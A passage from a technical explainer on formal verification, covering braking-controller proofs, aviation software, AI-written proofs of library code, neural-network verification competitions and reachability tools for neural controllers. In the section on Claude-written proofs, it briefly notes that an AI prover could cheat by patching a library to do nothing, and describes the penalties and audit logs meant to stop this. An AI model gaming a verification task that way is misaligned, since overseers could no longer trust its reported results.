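The states with B ≤ 0 then form the invariant, because B cannot become positive once it is zero or below. B resembles a Lyapunov function, but it does not have to decrease towards a target.

For a car at speed v, with brakes that deliver b and a stationary obstacle at distance d, a suitable function is the stopping distance minus the available distance:

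B = v²/2b − d

Under braking, v′ = −b and d′ = −v, so

B′ = vv′/b − d′ = −v + v = 0

and B stays constant. A crash means reaching d = 0 with some speed left, which would make B positive. A braking car that starts with B ≤ 0 therefore never crashes. At 20 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s², it needs 400/10 = 40 metres.

A car that only brakes is not much use, so let the controller choose every T seconds between braking and accelerating at a rate of up to A. While the car accelerates, B rises, and the controller has to leave room for that rise. It may accelerate only if

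vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/2b ≤ d

The first two terms are the distance the car covers during the cycle, and the last is its stopping distance afterwards. With T = 0.1 s and A = 2 m/s², the car covers 2.01 metres in the cycle and reaches 20.2 m/s, from which it needs another 40.8 metres to stop. The car may therefore accelerate only if it has at least 42.8 metres. Between 40 and 42.8 metres, it is still safe but must brake.

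The rest of the proof is induction over cycles. If a cycle starts with B ≤ 0 and the controller brakes, B does not change. If the controller accelerates, its check guarantees that B ≤ 0 at the end of the cycle, and B is lower earlier in the cycle. So the next cycle also starts with B ≤ 0, and the car never hits the obstacle. The collision theorem for two cars by Prebet and colleagues has the same structure. The proof holds whatever makes the request to accelerate, including a neural network or a language model, provided that the check runs before the command reaches the engine and that the distance in the formula is correct.

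On a wet road the brakes may deliver only 3 m/s². Braking from 20 m/s then takes 66.7 metres, and the proof no longer applies. A car that accelerated when it was 42.8 metres from the obstacle, as the controller permits, would hit it at 12.8 m/s (46 km/h). The theorem also depends on timing. If the controller sometimes needs half a second to decide, the minimum distance at which the car may accelerate on a dry road grows from 42.8 to 54.4 metres.

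### Proofs in aviation

The best-known industrial success of abstract interpretation is the static analyser Astrée, from the École normale supérieure in Paris. In 2003 it proved automatically that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow or a read outside an array. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC.

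Removing the false alarms took work specific to control software. Flight programs contain many digital filters, which reuse their earlier outputs as inputs. If a tool tracks only a range for each variable, the ranges appear to grow at every step and the tool finds no bound. Astrée's developers added ellipses that the filter's state does not leave, like the region V ≤ c in a Lyapunov proof.

The result is narrow, because a program that never divided by zero would pass the same analysis even if it moved the elevator in the wrong direction.

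For parts of the A380's software, Airbus also replaced unit tests, which each check one small function, with proofs about those functions. In 2011 the standards body RTCA published DO-333, a formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software. It lets manufacturers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if the method is sound and they justify every assumption. They must still run tests on the actual flight computer.

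ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, was harder to verify. It advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers had a computer optimise a very large table that scores each possible piece of advice in each situation, rather than writing the rules by hand, so nobody can judge the system's safety by reading the table. In that respect, ACAS X lies between a classical controller and a learned agent.

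In work they began publishing in 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins studied the table's advice using a separate model of the aircraft's motion. In the model, two aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speed. After a delay, the pilot who receives the advice accelerates up or down at no less than a stated rate until reaching the advised vertical speed. For each piece of advice, they derived the set of situations in which it is safe. They then used a theorem prover for hybrid systems to prove that, in those situations, the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

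They then compared these safe sets with the advice in an actual version of the table and found conflicts. Some may be deliberate, since the optimisation balances the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts, and the system can strengthen or reverse its advice a moment later. But each conflict gave the developers a specific situation to examine. The theorem covers the safe sets under the stated pilot response, but does not certify the whole table. The developers also stress-tested the table in simulation, and other researchers later compressed it into neural networks.

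### When the proof holds and the system fails

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each runs on several computers and keeps their copies of data consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
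|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the program to the network and disk | 11 | A request that arrives in pieces crashes the server |
| Verification tools | 3 | The verifier accepts incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | A duplicated packet can cause a request to run twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The crash in the first row occurred in Verdi, whose server assumed that one read from the network always returns a client's whole request. The proof relied on the same assumption, which does not hold on real networks. The last row shows that Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs, although they spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for them. Such bugs are common even in mature unverified systems. These were three research prototypes, so the proportions may not carry over to commercial software. Still, the proofs seem to have removed the bugs from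 the part they covered, and the remaining ones were in a few hundred lines around its edge. A test kit that Fonseca and colleagues built for those edges detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of mutated inputs, can also test the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of the zlib compression library and found a buffer overflow in the run-time system of Lean, the language of the verified code. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker for the Linux kernel that handled about 64 million mutated inputs without a crash, hang or memory leak. Fuzzing "tests what the proof trusts", in this case mainly the assumption that compiled C code on a real machine matches its mathematical model.

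The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, arose instead from errors in the requirements for a function named MCAS and in the assumptions of the safety analysis. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the nose appeared to be too high. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor although the aircraft had two, and it could act repeatedly. In both accidents the sensor's reading was far too high, and MCAS acted as its requirements specified. The main faulty assumption was that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds.

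No public account of the 737 MAX certification describes a formal proof of MCAS. Boeing relied on safety analyses, simulator sessions and flight tests, so the crashes do not show that formal verification failed. A proof that the code met its requirements would probably have succeeded, but it would not have prevented the crashes. Trying to prove the whole closed loop safe might have exposed the danger, but only if an engineer had included a faulty sensor in the uncertainty set and a slow or confused pilot in the model.

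The 737 MAX did have one defect that a check against requirements should catch. Boeing required a warning on every aircraft when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, but in 2019 the company acknowledged that the display software gave the warning only on aircraft with an optional indicator.

### Proofs that AI agents write

Until recently, cost was the main reason engineers proved so little of their software correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Within a year, several groups had used language models to write proofs on a scale that would have been impractical for human experts.

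In October 2026, Anthropic's security researchers and the company Theorem published proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work, and Lim and colleagues describe the method in detail. The method starts from fuzz harnesses, short programs that developers write to feed random bytes into a library and watch for crashes. It compiles each library and its harness into a single program, adding checks that turn memory errors into crashes. It then combines this program with formal models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, and automatically generates the theorem that the program does not crash on any input below 64 megabytes. Anthropic's model Claude writes the proof, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checks it.

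If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. This makes cheating possible, since a library patched to do nothing would never crash. The pipeline therefore penalises patches, gives credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for audit.

The proofs cover 239 harnesses. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the work took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A typical program had about 18,000 processor instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try.

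The models cover only single-threaded programs that have all their libraries built in, use a fixed amount of memory, and run on hardware that works correctly. Attempts to prove some targets failed, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets so that others can try.

Other projects have already overcome some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports proofs of security properties for the unmodified code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel, and found 11 bugs in it. They also found a bug in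 the formal model of the RISC-V processor, which the proofs assume is correct. The xv6 theorems cover safety properties, such as the absence of kernel crashes, but do not guarantee that every process keeps making progress. That gap would matter for a controller, because a braking program could be proved free of crashes and still hang forever.

### Choosing what to prove

Lim and colleagues think that the main bottleneck has moved from how to prove something to what to prove. They illustrate this with a small library they devised, which opens, reads and closes a data stream. Its fuzz harness reads only once, and the theorem that this harness never crashes is true. But the library limits each read to the total size of the stream instead of the number of bytes left. A client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream therefore gets 16 bytes from beyond the end. Programs normally read streams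 in pieces, so an ordinary client would trigger the error.

As a remedy, Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every legal sequence of calls with every legal argument. This requires rules for which sequences are legal. If the rules are too loose, the theorem fails because of misuse that is not the library's fault, and if they are too strict, real bugs go undetected. Lim and colleagues use agents to extract the rules from code and documentation, then check the results by hand. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. The proofs will be harder because they must cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls and any state the library keeps between them.

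A language model can also write the specification, but a proof checker offers little protection against a bad one. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company and so have a commercial interest in the point, describe a benchmark problem in which a model had to translate the false statement "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal logic. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a benchmark in which models wrote formal descriptions of real distributed systems. The descriptions were almost always well formed, but only about 46% conformed to the code.

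People have therefore kept control of the specifications in some of the most careful projects. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), agents built the proofs for part of a compression library, while humans retained authority over the models and specifications. In AlphaProof Code, about 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. Nobody needs to read the proofs, but an error in the specifications or processor model could make the theorem worthless.

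Sometimes the specification itself needs testing. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal specification of the standard interpreter's behavior. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers tested this specification by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the mismatches were known edge cases.

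The specification for control software also includes numbers about the physical world. An engineer could prove the braking controller safe for brakes that slow the car at 3 m/s² instead of 5. The new theorem would cover the wet road, but at 20 m/s the car would need 70 metres of clear road before it could accelerate, even in dry weather. Both theorems are easy to prove and a proof checker would accept either, so choosing between them takes measurements of tyres and roads, and a judgement about how much caution drivers will tolerate.

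## Proofs about a neural network on its own

The braking proof holds no matter what sends the request to accelerate, so it doesn't show how a neural network sending those requests would behave. Researchers have also tried to prove properties of the network itself. Since 2017, their standard test case has come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, in which 45 networks of 300 neurons each replaced the very large advice table. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

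One of the original properties is, roughly, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer writes the condition as a range for each of the five inputs. Together the ranges form a box, and the claim has this form:

For every input in the box, the output stays in a given set.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the verification problem in the same way, with a network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs that the network must never produce for those inputs. The problem involves no plant and no passage of time. For an image classifier, the input set usually contains every image whose colour values all lie within some small distance ε of those in a given photograph, and an output is unsafe if the correct label does not score highest. A classifier that produces no unsafe output for these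 images is called locally robust.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

Most of these networks use the same kind of neuron as the neural cruise controller, which replaces a negative sum with zero. This function is called ReLU, and a network with two such neurons is enough to show the main algorithms:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Here y is just the size of x, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier has to derive this from the weights.

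Interval bound propagation is abstract interpretation applied to neural networks. It computes the range of possible values one layer at a time. Each of the two neurons outputs something between 0 and 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2 on y. That bound is correct but too loose, because the two neurons can never both output 1.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y is at most 1. The same argument works for negative x, so the two cases together prove the bound. The split helps because it fixes which side of zero each neuron's input is on. With n undecided neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. In practice, the box often determines the side for many neurons before any splitting, and a good bound can prove a large group of cases at once.

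Better bounds come from keeping a straight line above and below each neuron instead of a range. Suppose a neuron's input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u. The line through the two end points lies above the ReLU:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and proves y ≤ 1 without splitting.

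The line below the ReLU can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the result is y ≥ x, which only proves that y is at least −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts these slopes to get the tightest bound and includes the splits in its calculation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron by its lines until only the inputs remain. This takes about as long as computing a gradient during training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once.

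Lines also lose information. For example, 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) is always zero, but the best choice of lines proves only that it is at most 1. Splitting the input range at zero makes both neurons linear on each side and gives the exact answer. According to Li and colleagues, tools therefore usually search quickly for a counterexample, then try the lines alone, and then split. They stop when they find a proof or a counterexample, or when they run out of time.

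### Why some networks take so long

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced the first solver to handle the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than the networks earlier tools could analyse. The solver keeps a tentative value for every neuron and repairs values that violate the ReLU rule. If repairs do not fix a neuron, the solver handles its active and inactive cases separately. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) showed that this method is a form of branch-and-bound.

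The Reluplex work also included a proof that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding out whether one exists is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the condition "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. One such neuron for each condition, added together, gives zero exactly when the whole puzzle is solved. To rule out fractions, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends. Asking whether both sums can be zero is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can answer that quickly for every puzzle, so none can verify every network quickly.

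*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that a single layer of neurons is enough for this hardness. Its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), filled a gap in the original proof, which had not established that a counterexample can be written in few enough digits to be checked quickly.

Worst-case results like these poorly predict how hard a particular network is to verify. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 checks within 116 seconds per check.

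### What the tools can do in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the annual contest that produced those figures. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran 13 tools on hardware of equal cost, up from the seven ranked a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The main track had 3,373 instances. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

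| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

Almost a third of the instances concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91%.

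The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 properties, although that network has 138 million parameters and Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large to verify. But the verifier failed on 77 of the 200 vision-transformer instances, where the networks are about two thousand times smaller. In those instances, no colour value changes by more than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

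The choice of instances partly explains this. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel vary, which leaves most neurons decided, though others let all 150,528 colour values vary. The transformer benchmark excludes every instance that simple linear bounds could prove. The architecture also matters, because a transformer multiplies computed quantities by each other, and linear bounds approximate a product badly. If two numbers both lie between −1 and 1, the standard linear bounds on their product allow any value from −1 to 1 when both numbers are 0, although the true product is then 0. These transformers had already been simplified to two or three layers, with one standard operation replaced, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

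Researchers can now compute bounds for large networks, but getting a bound tight enough to be useful is difficult. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates eight bounding methods on 44 networks, the largest with millions of neurons. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that such techniques can make "stupid mistakes" through overapproximation, although they work well in practice.

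Developers can also train networks to be easier to bound, but this makes them less accurate. One such classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN can certify 66.0% against changes of 2/255. For changes of 8/255, a network of the same design labels 57.2% correctly, and the tool can certify 35.5%. Even with this training, 2,994 of 60,000 checks across six such networks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

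### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier that is sound in theory can still have bugs in its code. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a right one. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong verdict or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, made 955 of these errors, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The other seven tools made 180 in total, including 94 by NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one by the winner.

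These counts probably understate the number of false proofs. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation if the tool supplies a working counterexample. If no tool finds one, "holds" earns full points whether or not the tool had a valid proof. SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, earned points for 204 "holds" verdicts, although its developer calls such verdicts unsound. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had filtered out most instances with counterexamples, so it could hardly expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong verdicts elsewhere. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it proved anything the winner could not.

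Two benchmarks address this. One builds networks from logic puzzles with known answers, much as the NP-completeness proof does. The other hides counterexamples where the usual searches are unlikely to find them.

Some disputes between verification tools have no clean answer because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs that add the same terms in a different order can therefore disagree about an input close to the boundary. Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of the constraints, so one tool's proof of a property and another's "refutation" of it could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the input box. If it breaks the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps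 its points, but the organisers do not use the result against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because even their reference program rounds.

A more thorough remedy is to make verifiers output proofs that a small, separate program can check, as Rocq's kernel checks proofs about software. The proof for the two-neuron example would list the two cases and, for each, the inequalities that rule out y > 1. For example, if x ≥ 0, then y = x and x ≤ 1, so y > 1 is impossible. Checking such a list takes only simple arithmetic, however complicated the verifier's search was. Several groups have built verifiers of this kind, and the organisers name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal.

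Checkable proofs would be especially useful for Vibecheck, the tool that came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong verdicts. It finished first on the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, because the winner lost more points for its single error than it gained from its six extra answers. This record is impressive, but it is a test of Vibecheck's soundness, not a proof. Its "holds" verdicts were checked only by the other tools' attempts to refute them, while the AI-written software proofs in Anthropic's project had to pass a proof checker.

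### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. The user adds random noise to an image many times, asks the network to label each noisy copy, and takes the majority vote. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far someone can alter the original image before the vote could change. If the noise on each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of noisy copies gets the winning label, the vote is safe within the radius

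R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

Moving the image by a distance r shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst possible network, all the other labels lie ahead of the movement, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to it. Even then, the winning label keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R.

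Nobody can measure p exactly, so the certificate is probabilistic. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The claim about every alteration therefore rests on a statistical estimate. The method works for networks of any size because it needs only their answers. But the certificate covers the majority vote, not the network's answer on a single clean image. The network also has to recognise very noisy images, which usually lowers accuracy.

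The radius measures the total change to the input as the square root of the sum of squared changes. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 allows any change to a single value. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values of a VGG-16 input, each can move by only 0.003, less than the 1/255 step between adjacent colour levels.

### How far proofs about language models have got

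In September 2026 Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also work on NeuralSAT, published *ZonoGPT*, subtitled "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is the kind of shape a verifier uses to enclose all possible values, such as ranges or lines. The field is still working towards verifying large GPT models.

A popular shape is the zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as a centre plus a list of directions, with a limit on how far the values may move along each one. Several values can share a direction, so the verifier tracks how they vary together. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The aim is to show that a finding about the model's inner workings on one input also holds for a bounded neighbourhood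 around it. The certificates cover attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each word to others. The first-layer experiment used five text samples, 12 attention heads and eight positions, or 480 checks at each size of change. A full zonotope would need about 590,000 directions for each attention score, so the method computes the bounds without listing the directions, in about a second per sample. It also extends to the second layer. Linear bounds did better than simple intervals on the small models in these experiments, but worse on GPT-2.

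Results are weaker for changes to actual words. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposed a framework for certifying fairness and robustness because swapping in a synonym can change a model's prediction. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested interval bounds on two-layer text models. For ordinarily trained models, the method certified nothing under synonym substitution, and the models' accuracy under the worst choice of synonyms could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%. Special training produced certificates, but only for small models on one task.

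The proofs about the competition's sentence classifiers leave out the language model that turns each sentence into numbers. They take those numbers as given and cover only a small network, with 128 hidden neurons, that uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. The box encloses the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. Of the 1,080 properties the tools checked, 418 hold and 662 fail. Some failures may be harmless, since a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence.

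*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why a verifier that treats the model as a black box cannot feasibly cover every possible text: it may have to try each one. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A proof needs a set of texts with a compact description, such as all texts that match a pattern, and a way to run the whole set through the model at once. No published proof comes close to covering everything a language-model agent like the driver in *DrivingBench* might do over a whole run.

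### Robustness is a weak specification

A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, because no alteration changes its answer. Benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from images that people have labelled, but that limits the proof to those images. A second photograph of the same road sign, taken a moment later from a slightly different angle, will usually differ from the first by far more than 1/255 at many pixels, so the theorem about the first photograph does not apply to it.

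A failed robustness property can reveal weaknesses that test accuracy does not. Two of the three traffic-sign classifiers in the competition classify more than 95% of German test images correctly, and the third about 82%. Across all three, the tools found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties and proved none. Even if the tools had proved all 45, the proofs would have covered only nine photographs, each with five sizes of alteration. They would not have covered snow, stickers or a sign missing from the training data.

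Larger boxes do not solve the problem, because a large enough box contains images that should have a different label. In text, this can happen after changing one word, as when "take" becomes "avoid" in medical advice. A proper specification would have to state which images show a stop sign, the same difficulty Seshia and colleagues raised about recognising people. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide the task into three proofs: one about the environment, one about the network's raw inputs and outputs, and one linking those numbers to the real problem. Interactive theorem provers can handle the first, the competition's tools address only the second, and the slides put question marks beside the third.

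Better specifications are possible where each input has a physical meaning. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. Their properties include robustness, monotonicity (a shift in certain readings must move the estimate in the expected direction), and rules that the estimate must fall in a given range under given conditions. Seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. The ACAS Xu inputs are also physical quantities, so "never advise clear of conflict here" is a requirement a pilot would recognise. But correct advice at every moment does not prove that two aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how they move between advisories.

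## Proofs about a neural network controlling a physical system

VerticalCAS, a small system related to ACAS X, uses nine networks to advise a pilot once a second whether to climb, descend or do neither. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 12 test problems in a yearly comparison of tools for verifying neural controllers. In one case, the pilot's aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second and is 129 feet above another aircraft, which is flying level. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

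If the networks advise against descending from the first second, a pilot who pulls up at 9.4 feet per second squared keeps a separation of at least about 103 feet. At 8.05 feet per second squared, which the benchmark also allows, the minimum separation falls to about 98 feet. The verification tools' results were consistent with these figures, with a proof for the higher acceleration and a violation for the lower one. Both cases use the same networks, so no property of the networks alone could distinguish them.

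Whether a controller reaches its target in time can also depend on how often it updates its command. Three tools proved that a neural controller updating every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into its target range in time. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that acts continuously. In that model, with the same controller, the pendulum reaches the range too late when it starts from one corner of the permitted states.

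### Following the loop step by step

A proof about the whole loop has to follow the network and the plant together. Reachability tools start with a set of states and repeat a cycle:

1. Enclose every command the network could give in the current set, using bound propagation.
2. Push the set through the plant's equations until the next command is due, covering the moments in between.
3. Check that the result contains no unsafe state, and start the next cycle from it.

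The unstable plant x′ = x + u shows what can go wrong. Its controller is a network with two neurons, u = 3·ReLU(−x) − 3·ReLU(x), which equals −3x. If the rate of change stays constant during each 0.1-second step, the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u, which simplifies to 0.8x. Any state that starts between −1 and 1 is therefore within 0.11 of zero after ten steps.

A tool that stores only ranges computes that u lies between −3 and 3, and that the next state lies between −1.4 and 1.4. This second range allows for x = 1 together with u = 3, but the network gives that command only at x = −1. After ten steps, the computed range for the state runs from −29 to 29, so the tool cannot rule out that the state grows without bound, even though the loop is stable.

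The remedy is to track how the command depends on the state. If the tool can bound u to within 0.1 of −3x, the next state is within 0.01 of 0.8x, and after ten steps the range extends only 0.15 in each direction. CROWN-Reach, which extends alpha-beta-CROWN to closed loops, does this by combining linear bounds on the network with polynomial bounds on the plant's motion.

Some excess remains, because the shapes that tools use never fit the true set exactly, and every cycle starts from the previous cycle's oversized result. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) measures how this excess grows for a rover that a neural network steers past a round obstacle. The paper compares two ways of computing all the states from which errors in the rover's position estimate could cause a collision within a given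 time. The tool NNV 2.0 encloses these states in simple shapes. The paper's own method works backwards in time on a grid, recording at each point how close the rover could come to the obstacle in the worst case. Over half a second, NNV's set was 1.86 times as large as the set from the paper's method. Over 2.5 seconds, it was 3.17 times as large, and it marked 29% of all the states in the study as dangerous instead of 9%.

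The grid avoids the accumulation but limits the number of state variables. With 100 points per dimension, the rover's three state variables need a million grid points, and a quadrotor with 12 would need 10²⁴.

### The cruise-control benchmark

One of the 12 problems is the small neural cruise controller from *NNV*. The lead car starts at 32.0 to 32.2 m/s and the follower at 30.0 to 30.2 m/s, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres. The lead car brakes with a requested deceleration of 2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the gap must satisfy the same rule as in *OVERT*, which requires a gap of at least 52 metres at 30 m/s. The controller issues ten commands a second, so a tool has to work through 50 cycles. All four tools proved the property, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds.

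The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a controller that never reacts to traffic would also satisfy it. In five seconds the lead car covers about 139 metres and slows to about 23 metres per second. A follower that held a constant 30.2 metres per second would cover 151 metres, reducing the smallest starting gap from 79 to 67 metres, which is still 15 more than required. It would break the rule about 1.6 seconds later. The proof does exclude gross errors, such as accelerating hard towards a braking car.

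Unlike the collision theorem by Prebet and colleagues, the benchmark covers only one gentle manoeuvre, and its speed ranges are 0.2 metres per second wide. Covering every pair of speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second would require 10,000 such proofs. The tool JuliaReach needed half a second for the first, so all of them would take about 80 minutes if each were as easy. Harder braking, and cars that are already accelerating at the start, would need further proofs.

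### What the four tools proved

In this table, "refuted" means a tool found a run that breaks the specification, "open" means the tool ended without an answer, and a dash means the report gives no result. Three problems include several controllers, and VerticalCAS has eight combinations of descent rate and pilot behaviour.

| Problem | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
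| Cruise control | 6 | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| Cart with a swinging weight | 4 | 3 proved | 3 proved | 3 proved | 2 proved |
| Unicycle robot | 4 | proved | proved | proved | – |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus last advice | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | proved | proved | proved | refuted |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 refuted, 1 open | 1 proved, 1 refuted | 1 proved, 1 refuted | – |
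| Airplane | 12 | refuted | refuted | refuted | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | proved | proved | proved | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved | proved | open | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | open | – | open | – |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 2 proved | 2 proved | 1 proved | 1 proved |
| Cart and pole | 4 | proved on a smaller set | open | – | – |

The entry is "unclear" because the report lists immrax's attitude result as a violation in its table but as a proof in its text. All of immrax's results also assume continuous action.

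Many of the starting sets are tiny. In the attitude problem, each of the six states starts within a range 0.01 wide. Covering −1 to 1 in all six would take about 6 × 10¹³ sets of this size. The quadrotor may start anywhere within 0.4 metres of a point in each direction, but it must start perfectly level and without rotating. CROWN-Reach cut this set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only with a set whose sides were a hundred times shorter.

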